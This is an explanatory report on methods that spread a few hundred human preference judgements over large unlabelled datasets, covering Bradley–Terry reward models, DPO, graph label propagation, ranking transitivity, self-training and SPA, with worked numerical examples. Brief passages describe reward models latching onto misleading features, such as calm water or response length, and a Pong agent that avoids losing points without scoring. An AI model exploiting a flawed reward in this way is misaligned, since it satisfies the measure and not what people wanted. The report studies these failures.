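# Spreading a small amount of human feedback over large datasets: methods, assumptions and reliability

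## Human preference labels and what it means to spread them

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems train them partly on human preferences. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, and a training algorithm then changes the system so that it produces more outputs like the ones they picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human judgements are slow to collect, and a small project may have money for only a few hundred comparisons, while a system can produce millions of outputs. Several families of methods try to make up for this shortage by having a machine label the remaining outputs based on the human judgements.

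### One comparison, from annotator to trained model

An annotator types a question to a language model, such as how to get red wine out of a carpet, and marks the better of two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rating scales with five or eight points that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", although developers generally reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response won. The label records only which response was better, so both may still be bad.

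A win or a loss is not yet a number that a training algorithm can push upwards. The standard way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

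The scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out r. Developers fit it by minimising a loss over all the preference pairs, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower, so the pairs that the network gets wrong have the most influence on training. Once the reward model fits the pairs reasonably well, developers use it in place of the annotator. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

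Unlike a chess player, whose rating settles over many games, a response is usually compared only once, with one other response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point to this sparseness in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* when they ask why a model built for matching players in games should work for text. The reward model has to infer the score of a new response from its resemblance to responses that people did compare. An ordinary reward model therefore already extends a few judgements to many unjudged cases. Methods for spreading labels do this more aggressively and from fewer judgements.

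Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model without a separate reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. A response scores higher the more probable the model in training makes it relative to the frozen copy. (The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, times a constant.) These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry loss, and training adjusts the language model to reduce it. DPO needs preference pairs just as RLHF does, and wrong labels affect the language model directly.

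### What a comparison costs, and how often people agree

Estimates of the price of a label vary widely because the tasks differ. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare video clips of one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, or less than a cent each. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier papers for an estimate of 5 to 10 minutes and $10 to $30 per comparison when an expert is needed. At that rate, 500 comparisons cost $5,000 to $15,000, and 50,000 cost $500,000 to $1.5 million.

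Lambert gives no price per comparison, but he estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The data arrives over about six weeks, and he expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches. Preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer who moves to a new model has a reason to buy new labels. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether and use labels from another AI system.

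People also disagree with each other. HH-RLHF is a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between HH-RLHF's annotators, compared with 50% by chance. This disagreement limits what label accuracy can show about machine-made labels. Label accuracy, the usual test, is the share of machine-made labels that match human labels the developers held back. If a second person would match the held-back label only 63% of the time, a machine that matches it 60% of the time is nearly as accurate as that person.

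Galatolo and Beloucif treat the 63% as a ceiling. Strictly speaking it is the score that a second annotator would get, and a labeller that always gave the majority's answer might beat it. How far depends on where the disagreement sits:

- Suppose all pairs are equally hard, and each annotator independently gives the majority's answer with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals 63% when p is about 0.755, so a perfect labeller would reach roughly 75%.
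- Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the other 74%. Agreement is again 63% (0.26 plus half of 0.74), and now nothing can beat 63%.

If annotators answer independently, the true ceiling is between these two cases. A developer who measures 90% on labels like these should check the test data for leakage.

### "Preference propagation" and its several meanings

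Seed labels are the small set of judgements that people actually made. *Spread Preference Annotation* uses "seed" in this sense to describe a method in which a language model adds its own annotations to a small human-annotated set. The unlabelled pool is the large set of cases that no person has judged, and a pseudo-label is a label that a machine assigns to a case in the pool. Galatolo and Beloucif start from at most 500 seed labels and assign pseudo-labels to as many as 50,000 pairs. A case can also be a single response. Lee and colleagues use a pool of single responses left over from other kinds of training and give each one a pseudo-label of "winning" or "losing".

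In this report, preference propagation means any method that extends human judgements from the cases people judged to cases they did not. No single standard algorithm has that name, and searching for the phrase will mostly turn up other things.

The phrase is well established in recommender systems. *RippleNet* (2018) starts from the items a user has clicked on and spreads the user's interest to other items by following links, one at a time, in a knowledge graph (a network of facts, such as which director made which film). It then estimates the probability that the user will click on a given item. *RecNet* (2026) uses the phrase for a different process, in which software agents collect changes in one user's stated tastes and pass them on to whole communities of users and items with similar interests.

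Network research adds two more meanings. *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation* (2017) infers a person's preferences from the known preferences of their contacts. This spreads judgements across people, whereas *RippleNet* spreads one person's taste across items. In *Label propagation for clustering* (2017), "node preference" is a number for how strongly a point in a network passes its label to its neighbours, and is unrelated to what anyone likes. Galatolo and Beloucif use "label propagation", which strictly means an algorithm on a graph, for a method that has no graph.

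The imitation-learning version comes closest to the sense used here, and it is simple enough to show the trade-off. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) had people supervise a simulated car. Before the car acts, the software predicts its path for the next second, in ten steps, and draws it on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over. The software treats this as one human judgement that the person's steering was better than the car's at that moment. It then copies the judgement to each of the next few predicted positions, as if the person had made the same correction there. But the person never saw the car in those positions, and the right correction there might be different.

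Copying the labels still worked well. After 10,000 steps of training, the car completed 76% of its test drives, with a human at the wheel for about 2,900 of those steps. The best competing method reached 46%, with a human driving for 4,900 steps. Copying to four future positions, less than half a second of driving, gave the best results, and copying much further made the car drive worse. Cai and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the car falls short of the human driver. As the copying reaches further, one term of the bound shrinks because the training data covers more of the situations the car will get into, while another grows because more of the copied labels are wrong. All the driving was in simulation, and the analysis assumes that the human's correction was right.

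### Where the question came from in alignment research

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, took up the problem in the mid-2010s. In 2016 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a series of posts on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward for everything it does. Christiano considered a learner that receives rewards only occasionally, because a person has to supply them, and asked how few of these labels would be enough. An article from the Future of Life Institute describes the larger worry behind the work, which is that people will need to measure how well machines do what humans want even after the machines surpass them.

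Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, a page on the same problem, divides it into parts that machine learning already had names for, including active learning (asking people about the most informative cases) and semi-supervised learning (combining labelled and unlabelled data). The author's reason for wanting efficient feedback has little to do with saving money. It makes training methods that involve more human interaction practical, and the author thinks those methods tend to be better.

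In a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, a person compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and the agent trained on the model's scores for the rest of its behaviour. With 700 human comparisons, agents performed nearly as well on eight robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. With 900 comparisons, in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour according to the paper, or about 0.1% according to the abstract in the conference proceedings.

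In a side experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training and none later. The reward model kept supplying scores but did badly, because the agent moved on to behaviour unlike anything in the clips. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same volley more or less forever.

### Pseudo-labels add no new human judgement

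The Pong result has a general explanation. A program computes each pseudo-label from the seed labels, the unlabelled cases, and whatever the model already contained before it received either. People add no judgements after the seed labels, so 50,000 pseudo-labels computed from 500 seed labels contain only 500 human judgements about the question being labelled.

Any gain over training on the seed labels alone must therefore come from the other two ingredients, the pool and the model. The pool shows which kinds of response occur and which ones resemble each other. The model may bring knowledge from its earlier training, including the opinions of other people whose writing or ratings it learned from. Those opinions are also human judgements, but they don't come from these annotators or concern these cases. Neither ingredient is useful without an assumption about which cases are alike, in the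 sense that the same judgement holds for both.

Suppose that all the seed pairs are answers to questions about software, and that the annotators consistently chose the shorter answer. If the pool contains letters of condolence, the seed labels don't show whether people would prefer the shorter letter. A method will label these pairs anyway, and whether the labels are right depends on whether length affects preference in the same way for condolence letters as for software answers. A bigger pool doesn't make this assumption more likely to hold, and if it is false, training on the extra labels can produce a worse model than training on the seed labels alone.

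Researchers have four main views of where a trustworthy assumption might come from. The first is that similarity between cases is enough, so labels can pass from each judged case to its neighbours on a graph. The second relies on self-training, in which a model learns from the seed labels, labels the pool, and trains again on both. The third is that a pretrained language model already contains most of what is needed, and that a small classifier on its internal activations (a probe) or a direct instruction to judge (an LLM judge) can extract it. The fourth is that no assumption is safe unchecked, so people should use part of their labelling budget to correct the machine's labels.

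## The case for spreading labels by similarity between cases

Researchers who favour spreading labels by similarity expect the arrangement of the data to provide most of the information needed to label it. If cases fall into groups whose members deserve the same label, a person has to judge only a few cases in each group, and a program can label the rest by their similarity to those cases.

*Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) illustrates this with scanned handwritten digits. Two people's 2s can differ in so many pixels that a direct comparison would not match them. But a large collection contains many intermediate 2s, each only slightly different from the next, so a label can pass along this path in small steps. Posts in an online discussion form similar paths because people quote each other. The first and last posts may share few words, but a chain of quotations connects them.

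### Label propagation on a graph

In 2003, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty gave this idea a precise form in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. The iterative version, label propagation, has four steps:

1. Make every case a node in a graph, whether it has a seed label or belongs to the unlabelled pool. Give the link between cases i and j the weight w_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / α²). Here x_i is the list of numbers that describes case i, and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Identical cases get a weight of 1, cases at distance α get 0.37, and cases at distance 2α get 0.02.
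2. Set each seed node to its label, 1 or 0. The other nodes can start at any value.
3. Replace the value of every node with the weighted average of its neighbours' values.
4. Set the seed nodes back to their labels, and repeat from step 3 until the values stop changing.

Step 4 matters because repeated averaging would otherwise wash out the seed labels and leave every node with the same value.

A program can also skip the repetition. Once the values have settled, each case in the pool equals the weighted average of its neighbours, which gives one linear equation per case. Solving them all together gives

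h_U = (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL y_L

U stands for the pool and L for the seeds. W_UU contains the weights of links within the pool, and W_UL contains the weights of links between the pool and the seeds. D_UU is a diagonal matrix of each pool case's total link weight, and y_L lists the seed labels. There is exactly one solution if every connected part of the graph contains a seed. This solution minimises ½ Σ w_ij (h_i − h_j)², which penalises differences in value between linked cases, more heavily for stronger links.

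The value of an unjudged case is the probability that a random walk starting there reaches a seed labelled 1 before a seed labelled 0. At each step, the walk follows a link with probability proportional to its weight. The value can also be pictured as the case's voltage in an electrical circuit, where each link of weight w is a resistor with resistance 1/w, the seeds labelled 1 are held at one volt, and the seeds labelled 0 are grounded.

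### A chain of five cases

Suppose five cases form a chain, each linked to the next with weight 1. A person has labelled one end 1 (good) and the other end 0 (bad). If the three middle cases start at 0, the first round of averaging gives them 0.5, 0 and 0. The second gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the third gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The values eventually settle at 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, which puts the centre case halfway between good and bad.

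If the weight of the third link is cut to 0.1, its resistance rises from 1 to 10, and the resistance of the whole chain becomes 13. The voltage falls by 1/13 across each ordinary link and by 10/13 across the weak one. The middle cases get 12/13, 11/13 and 1/13, or about 0.92, 0.85 and 0.08. If the program calls everything above 0.5 good, the boundary between good and bad falls at the weak link, and the case in the centre is now clearly good.

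The person's two judgements are the same in both versions. Only the measure of similarity between the third and fourth cases has changed.

### What has to be true of the data

Methods of this kind rely on some combination of three assumptions:

- **Smoothness:** if two cases are close together in a region where cases are dense, their labels should be the same or nearly the same.
- **Cluster:** cases in the same cluster probably have the same label. Put another way, the boundary between labels runs through regions that contain few cases.
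- **Manifold:** cases described by many numbers lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. A scan of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 numbers, but handwritten 2s vary in only a few ways, such as slant and the size of the loop. Similarity should then depend on distance along the surface.

The manifold assumption concerns only the cases, not their labels. It becomes useful when combined with smoothness, the assumption that nearby points on the surface have similar labels.

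The same data can satisfy these assumptions for one question but not for another. When Zhu used graphs to separate 1s from 2s, the better graphs beat a support vector machine (a standard classifier that ignores the unlabeled data) unless there were very few labels. The graphs did not beat it at separating odd digits from even ones, probably because odd digits form at least five clusters, some of which look more like even digits than like other odd digits. Judging whether one response is better than another may be closer to separating odd from even digits than to separating 1s from 2s.

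Results also varied greatly with which images were linked, and Zhu describes graph design as more of an art than a science. Linking each image only to its ten nearest neighbours worked better than linking every image to every other. Zhu suspects that the many weak links between different classes add up in a fully connected graph.

### Using preferences instead of classes

A preference label doesn't fit directly into this scheme. A digit's label can be held fixed, but an annotator who compares two responses doesn't assign a value to either. One solution is to treat each response as a node with an unknown score and require only that the winner of each comparison score higher than the loser. Another is to treat each pair of responses as a node, with a label for which one was preferred.

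*How Many Pairwise Preferences Do We Need to Rank a Graph Consistently?* (Saha, Shivanna and Bhattacharyya, 2018) starts with a graph of items, such as films linked by genre, and assumes that linked items have scores that differ by at most a small constant. Under this assumption, someone who prefers a certain thriller to a certain comedy will probably prefer a second thriller to that comedy too. The method then builds a second graph whose nodes are pairs of items. It links two pairs if their first members are the same or linked, and their second members are too. Each pair has the label +1 or −1, depending on which item ranks higher, and a classifier trained on the judged pairs labels the others.

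The similarity measure needs to account for the order of responses within a pair. If an annotator prefers response a to response b, the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) have opposite labels. But when a program compares pairs by joining their two texts, (a, b) and (b, a) look almost identical, so the graph passes the same label to both.

One remedy is to describe each pair by the difference x_a − x_b, which changes sign when the responses swap places. Another is to include both orders as nodes, with opposite seed labels, and to use link weights that stay the same when both linked pairs are reversed. Label propagation then gives (b, a) the negative of the value it gives (a, b), because reversing every pair and changing the sign of every value leaves the averaging equations unchanged, and these equations have only one solution.

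Saha and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons the graph saves. Without any assumption about how n items relate, recovering their ranking from randomly chosen pairs can take on the order of n² comparisons. With the graph, (n²k)^(2/3) are enough, where k is the smallest number of groups the items can be divided into so that all items in a group are linked to each other. For 10,000 items and the best case of k = 1, this is about 215,000 comparisons instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

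That is a large reduction, but it still amounts to more than 20 comparisons per item, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually gets one. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee to a developer spreading 500 judgements over 50,000 pairs. Assumptions other than the graph can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Saha and colleagues cite an earlier result that on the order of n log n random comparisons suffice if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

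### Passing judgements along rankings

We can also infer labels from relations other than resemblance. If a person prefers a to b and b to c, it seems safe to infer that they prefer a to c, even if a and c look nothing alike. This property is called transitivity.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, describes SeqRank, a method that trains robots from comparisons of short clips of their behaviour. Ordinary RLHF draws two new clips for each judgement. SeqRank compares each new clip with one that the person has already judged, to link the judgements.

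In the better of its two versions, the person compares each new clip with the best clip so far. Suppose five clips have true rewards of 2, 5, 1, 8 and 6, and the person sees them in that order. The person prefers the 5 to the 2 and to the 1, and then prefers the 8 to the 5, so the program infers that the 8 also beats the 2 and the 1. Finally, the person prefers the 8 to the 6. These four judgements give six preference pairs. For clips in random order, the average approaches two pairs per judgement, and 100 judgements give about 192 pairs. The other version compares each new clip with the most recent one and gives about 139 pairs from 100 judgements.

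Comparing with the best clip so far raised the average reward on simulated walking and running tasks by 29.0% over ordinary pairwise comparison. On tasks where a robot arm handles objects, the average success rate rose by 25.0%. The theory assumes a person who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, but Hwang and colleagues also report improvements with real human feedback. They point out that the inferred pairs are not independent of the judged ones, so 192 of them are less informative than 192 separate judgements.

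A full ranking yields even more pairs. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) insert each new recording into a sorted list by asking the person to compare it with recordings already there. Halving the list at each comparison sorts 100 recordings with at most 573 judgements, which gives an order for all 4,950 pairs. In a simulated task where an agent must cross a row of lava, agents trained this way earned an average of 17.65 points, compared with 8.70 for standard RLHF with the same number of comparisons. Each method had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

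They also warn that their method may be sensitive to noisy judgements. Suppose the person comparing the five clips mistakenly prefers clip 5 to clip 8. Clip 5 remains the best so far, and when clip 6 then beats it, the program infers that clip 6 also beats clip 8. That one mistake in four judgements makes two of the seven labels wrong.

Transitivity can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Imagine three annotators who rank three responses as follows:

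| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, and two of the three prefer B to C. A program that infers that the group prefers A to C is wrong, because two of the three prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the program pools their judgements. An ordinary reward model can't represent the cycle either, because it gives each item a single score, and A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

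### Passing judgements through time and between tasks

Cai and colleagues' driving software links cases that are close in time by copying a person's correction to the car's next few predicted positions. The similarity weakens with each step.

PEARL, a method for robot arms, transfers preferences from a task that people have judged to one they haven't. It matches recordings from the two tasks by optimal transport, which pairs up two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Recordings of different tasks may have no measurements in common, so PEARL calculates the mismatch from distances within each task. Two recordings that are far apart in the old task should be matched with two that are far apart in the new one.

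This requires that only one matching preserve the distances between recordings. Suppose the judged recordings lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, in order from worst to best, and the new ones lie at 10, 11 and 13. Only one matching preserves all the distances, and it carries the preferences over in the right order. If the positions were 0, 1 and 2 in the old task and 10, 11 and 12 in the new one, a matching that reversed every preference would preserve the distances equally well, and we couldn't tell from the distances alone which matching was right.

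### How far one comparison reaches

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the graph picture to ordinary reward models. The nodes are all the responses that a language model could give to a prompt. Some links between them come from human comparisons, and others come from similarities that the reward model learned in its earlier training, such as similarity of meaning. To estimate how much better one response is than another, the reward model in effect follows a path between them, using similarity to move within a cluster of responses and human comparisons to jump between clusters. Each step adds uncertainty, much as resistors in series add resistance.

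If this is right, developers can apply each judgement to more cases by choosing which responses to compare. Qiu and colleagues test one way of doing this. A language model normally writes each response independently, but they have it write a tree of responses, in which several responses share an opening and then diverge.

They built datasets of about 20,000 pairs each way and trained a language model on each. The model trained on trees won an average of 65% of comparisons with the other model: 74% in general conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in summarising dialogues. An annotator who skips the shared openings also reads about a fifth less text on average, but no less for the dialogue summaries.

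GPT-4 made the preference labels in place of people and also judged the results, so any bias in its judgments would affect training and testing in the same way. A further check against ground-truth labels led to the same conclusion.

The theory behind the trees favours them less consistently than these results do. It predicts that trees do better when responses are very diverse and the similarity links leave substantial uncertainty, but that independent responses do better if that uncertainty shrinks towards zero. For less diverse responses, it predicts that the two methods scale the same way.

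### Close together and opposite in value

Two responses can be nearly identical and still deserve opposite labels. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You can't take these two medicines together" differ by a single word. An embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text) may place them close together because they have the same topic, style and length. A graph built on that embedding would link them strongly. If the medicines are dangerous together, a good label on the second response would then spread to the first.

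Spreading labels by similarity relies on the cluster assumption, which here means that few responses fall between the good ones and the bad ones. But language models produce plenty of responses that are fluent, relevant and slightly wrong. Adding unlabelled data makes the spread labels less reliable if it fills the gap with responses like these.

A misleading feature can have the same effect even when good and bad cases are far apart. In some of the tasks that Chen and colleagues designed, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. Reward models trained on such data often learned to reward a misleading feature like this instead of the real goal. A similarity measure that gives weight to the ripples would treat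 an agent standing idle in a corner as similar to one that has reached the goal.

### When more unlabelled data flattens the answer

In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (2009), Nadler, Srebro and Zhou found a problem that arises even if the similarity measure is good. If the data has two or more dimensions and the pool grows without limit while the number of seed labels stays fixed, the 2003 method gives almost every case the same value. The exceptions are narrow spikes at the seeds, where the value jumps to match the label.

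The cause is the penalty on differences between linked cases. Consider a spike of radius ε around a seed. Its slope is about 1/ε, and the penalty depends on the slope squared, 1/ε². But the spike occupies a volume proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the total penalty is proportional to ε^(d−2). With three or more dimensions, this shrinks to zero as the spike narrows. (Two dimensions need a slightly different shape of spike, with the same result.) The method can therefore match every seed label with almost no penalty, while the seeds have no influence on its predictions everywhere else. In one dimension the penalty grows as the spike narrows, which is why the method worked so well on the chain of five cases.

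The random walk leads to the same conclusion. In a huge pool with only a few seeds, the walker takes so long to reach a seed that its starting point no longer affects which one it reaches.

Nadler and colleagues demonstrated this with 3,000 points in two clusters and two seed labels in each. With labels of +1 and −1 and the boundary at zero, the method got 45% of the points wrong, little better than chance. A better-chosen boundary separated the clusters sensibly, so the values still contained useful information. Stopping the step-by-step version after 1,000 rounds, before it had converged, reduced the error to about 17%.

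Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem in 2003. When they sorted images of 1s from images of 2s, most of the values were close to 1, so the program labelled most of the images as the same digit. They warned against fully trusting the graph and rescaled the values to match the expected proportion of each digit, which improved accuracy significantly.

Preference pairs have an advantage here because, if the graph includes both orders of every pair, exactly half of the correct labels are +1 and the symmetry puts the boundary at zero. But if the solution is flat, nearly all the values are tiny, so their size isn't a useful measure of confidence and gives a developer little help in deciding which pseudo-labels to keep.

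Some graph methods avoid the problem. One builds its answer from a small number of the smoothest patterns on the graph, and its solution doesn't go flat as the pool grows. Nadler and colleagues attribute this method's success to the cluster assumption, so it still depends on a sparse region between the labels.

### Learning which cases are similar

Supporters of the similarity view can reply that most of these failures come from a bad measure of similarity, and that a program can learn a better one. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2003. They gave each feature of the data its own distance scale and adjusted the scales until the values in the pool were as close as possible to 0 or 1. Features that don't help separate the cases lose influence.

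They measured decisiveness by entropy, which is 1 bit for a case at 0.5 and 0 for a case at 0 or 1. In the chain of five cases, the average entropy of the middle cases is 0.87 bits with equal links and 0.47 with the third link weakened, so weakening that link is better by this criterion. But weakening the second link instead also gives 0.47, and the case in the centre then gets the opposite label. Entropy doesn't show whether a confident label is correct. In practice, the program can't weaken just any link, because it adjusts only a few scales. Zhu and colleagues found that their method could reach few of the possible low-entropy labellings.

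A model can also learn from human preferences which cases to treat as similar. In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 849,000 preference pairs to predict which response people preferred, and used its internal representation of each pair to measure similarity. They then searched existing datasets for pairs that resembled a small set of target examples, and trained a reward model on those pairs before training it on the target data.

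The reward model agreed with human labels on helpfulness 75.09% of the time with pairs picked using an embedding learned from preferences, 73.01% with pairs picked using an ordinary embedding, and 71.23% with randomly picked pairs. The ordinary embedding therefore gained less than two percentage points over random selection, and learning from preferences roughly doubled that gain. All the selected pairs already had labels, so this tests only the measure of similarity.

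The improvement needed far more than a few judgements. Some of the 849,000 pairs came from HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied the target examples, so the learned measure may have done better partly because it was trained on similar data. A developer with 500 seed labels could use such a measure, but the results would then depend on many other people's preferences as well as on the arrangement of the data.

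## The case for letting a model trained on the few labels label the rest

Self-training uses a reward model trained on the seed labels to label the rest of the data, so it doesn't need the similarity measure that graph methods require to spread labels. Proponents argue that the model's labels are correct often enough to be useful for training, and that its confidence is a fairly good indicator of which ones are correct.

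### The self-training loop

For preference pairs, the loop has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the seed labels.
2. Run it on every pair in the pool. It gives each response a probability of being the better one. The more probable winner becomes the pseudo-label, and its probability, which lies between 0.5 and 1, is the model's confidence.
3. Keep the pairs whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.8, and set the others aside.
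4. Train the model on the seed labels and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model. Some pairs that fell short before may now pass, and some labels may change.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a confidence of 0.8 means that the two scores differ by about 1.4. The third step, filtering by confidence, helps only if the model is right more often when it is more confident. Suppose the model labels 72% of 10,000 pairs correctly. If it is right on 90% of the 4,000 pairs where it is most confident and on 60% of the others, keeping only those 4,000 for training raises label accuracy from 72% to 90%. If it is right on 72% of both groups, the filter discards 6,000 pairs without improving accuracy.

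Retraining a model on the pairs it already labels confidently can still teach it something, because those pairs contain other information. Suppose the seed labels have taught a reward model that people prefer answers that give a source, and answers with sources in the pool also tend to have a clear structure. The model labels these pairs confidently because of the sources, and retraining teaches it to favour clear structure too. It can then rank pairs in which neither answer gives a source. If people do like clear structure, the model has learned something true that the seed labels did not show. Otherwise, retraining has introduced an error that later rounds will reinforce.

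### What confidence filtering did for reward models

Park, Seo and colleagues applied this loop to robot training in *SURF* (2022). Their reward model labelled pairs of clips that no one had judged. Of these labels, it learned only from those it was confident in. They also randomly trimmed the clips in a pair and kept the pair's label, assuming that slight trimming would not change which clip was better. On simulated robots, the combination needed fewer comparisons than the leading method of the time. The comparisons came from a program that could read the true reward, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the method would work with inconsistent human judges.

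The same loop works for language models. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. It trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on a quarter of the labels and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a sixteenth, then ran three rounds with a threshold of 0.8. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so it labelled a separate pool of 990,000 pairs without new seed labels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which the better response is known.

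| Model | Seed labels | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM 0.4B | none | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. This is good evidence because the results were scored against a fixed answer key, not by a language model. He and colleagues also found that Gemma was underconfident in the middle of the confidence range before self-training, and that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely afterwards, especially at high confidence. A chatbot trained on the improved Gemma's labels scored 2.29 out of 10, compared with 1.76 for one trained on the seed-only version's labels, though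 GPT-4 did this scoring.

But the loop did not help on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. Gemma scored 50% on them before any preference training, 36% after training on the seed labels and 36% after three rounds of the loop. He and colleagues attribute this to length, because longer responses tend to win on the ordinary chat questions and simpler ones on the difficult questions, and a small model struggles to learn both patterns. Training on all the labels gave only 37.5%, so the missing labels would have helped little.

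The seed sets were also large. Even the smallest, with 43,750 labels, is nearly ninety times the size of the 500-label set that a small project might collect. He and colleagues warn that a model trained on scarce labels may not learn enough to label the pool accurately, and that its errors could then spread. They expect the confidence filter to reduce this risk substantially.

### How training on wrong labels can correct them

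*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows when a model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. The argument relies on small changes that shouldn't affect the correct label, such as cropping a picture or rewording a sentence. Two cases are neighbours if such changes can make them identical. The model is trained both to fit the pseudo-labels and to give each case the same label as its altered versions.

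The expansion condition requires small groups of cases to have many neighbours. If a group within one class is no larger than the set of mislabelled cases in that class, the group and its neighbours together must be at least c times as large as the group alone, where c is greater than 3.

Suppose a class has 100 cases, the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10 of them, and c is 4. A model that repeats all 10 mistakes and treats neighbours alike must also be wrong on at least 30 cases whose pseudo-labels are right, so it disagrees with at least 30 pseudo-labels. A model that labels all 100 cases correctly disagrees with only 10, so training favours it.

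In the simplest case, where neighbours always share the same true label and the model always gives them the same label, the theorem limits the model's error to 2/(c − 1) times the error of the pseudo-labels. With c = 4, an error of 10% falls to at most 6.7%. The theorem applies only if the pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of each class.

The correction depends on mislabelled cases having correctly labelled neighbours. If a reward model trained on software questions gets every condolence letter wrong, rewording one letter produces another condolence letter with the same wrong label. A model trained on these labels can then repeat every mistake and still give neighbouring cases the same label. Expansion fails for this group, and self-training does not correct the errors.

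*SURF* fits the theorem fairly closely, since trimming a clip is a small change that preserves the label. The loop used by He and colleagues does not require agreement between altered versions of a response, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. In both cases, the expansion condition is hard to check on real preference data, because that would require knowing which labels are wrong.

### Reading labels from a language model's own probabilities

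A language model trained with DPO already contains a reward model, so it can label new pairs without a separate one. *Spread Preference Annotation* presents a method, SPA, in which the model also writes the responses it labels. In the paper's experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was first trained on 2,000 seed labels, or 3.3% of the public UltraFeedback dataset. The model then wrote two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts, labelled the pairs, and was trained on them with DPO. Two more rounds used 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

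SPA scores each response as DPO does, by how much training has changed its probability. Suppose the model now gives the first response e¹⁰ times its original probability and the second response e⁵ times. With DPO's constant set to 0.1, the scores are 1.0 and 0.5. The chance that the first response is better is σ(1.0 − 0.5), or 62%, so SPA labels it as the preferred response.

A response's raw probability reflects many things besides preference. Every extra word lowers it, for example, and stock phrases are more probable than unusual ones. Dividing by the response's original probability cancels much of this and leaves mainly the effect of preference training.

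SPA keeps the 10% of labels in which the model has the least confidence, but trains on them as if they were only 90% certain. It finds them using an exaggerated version of the model, made by extending the current round's changes a little further, because a model is bad at spotting errors in labels it has just produced. These precautions raised the final win rate from 19.9% to 21.1%, so most of the improvement came from the basic loop.

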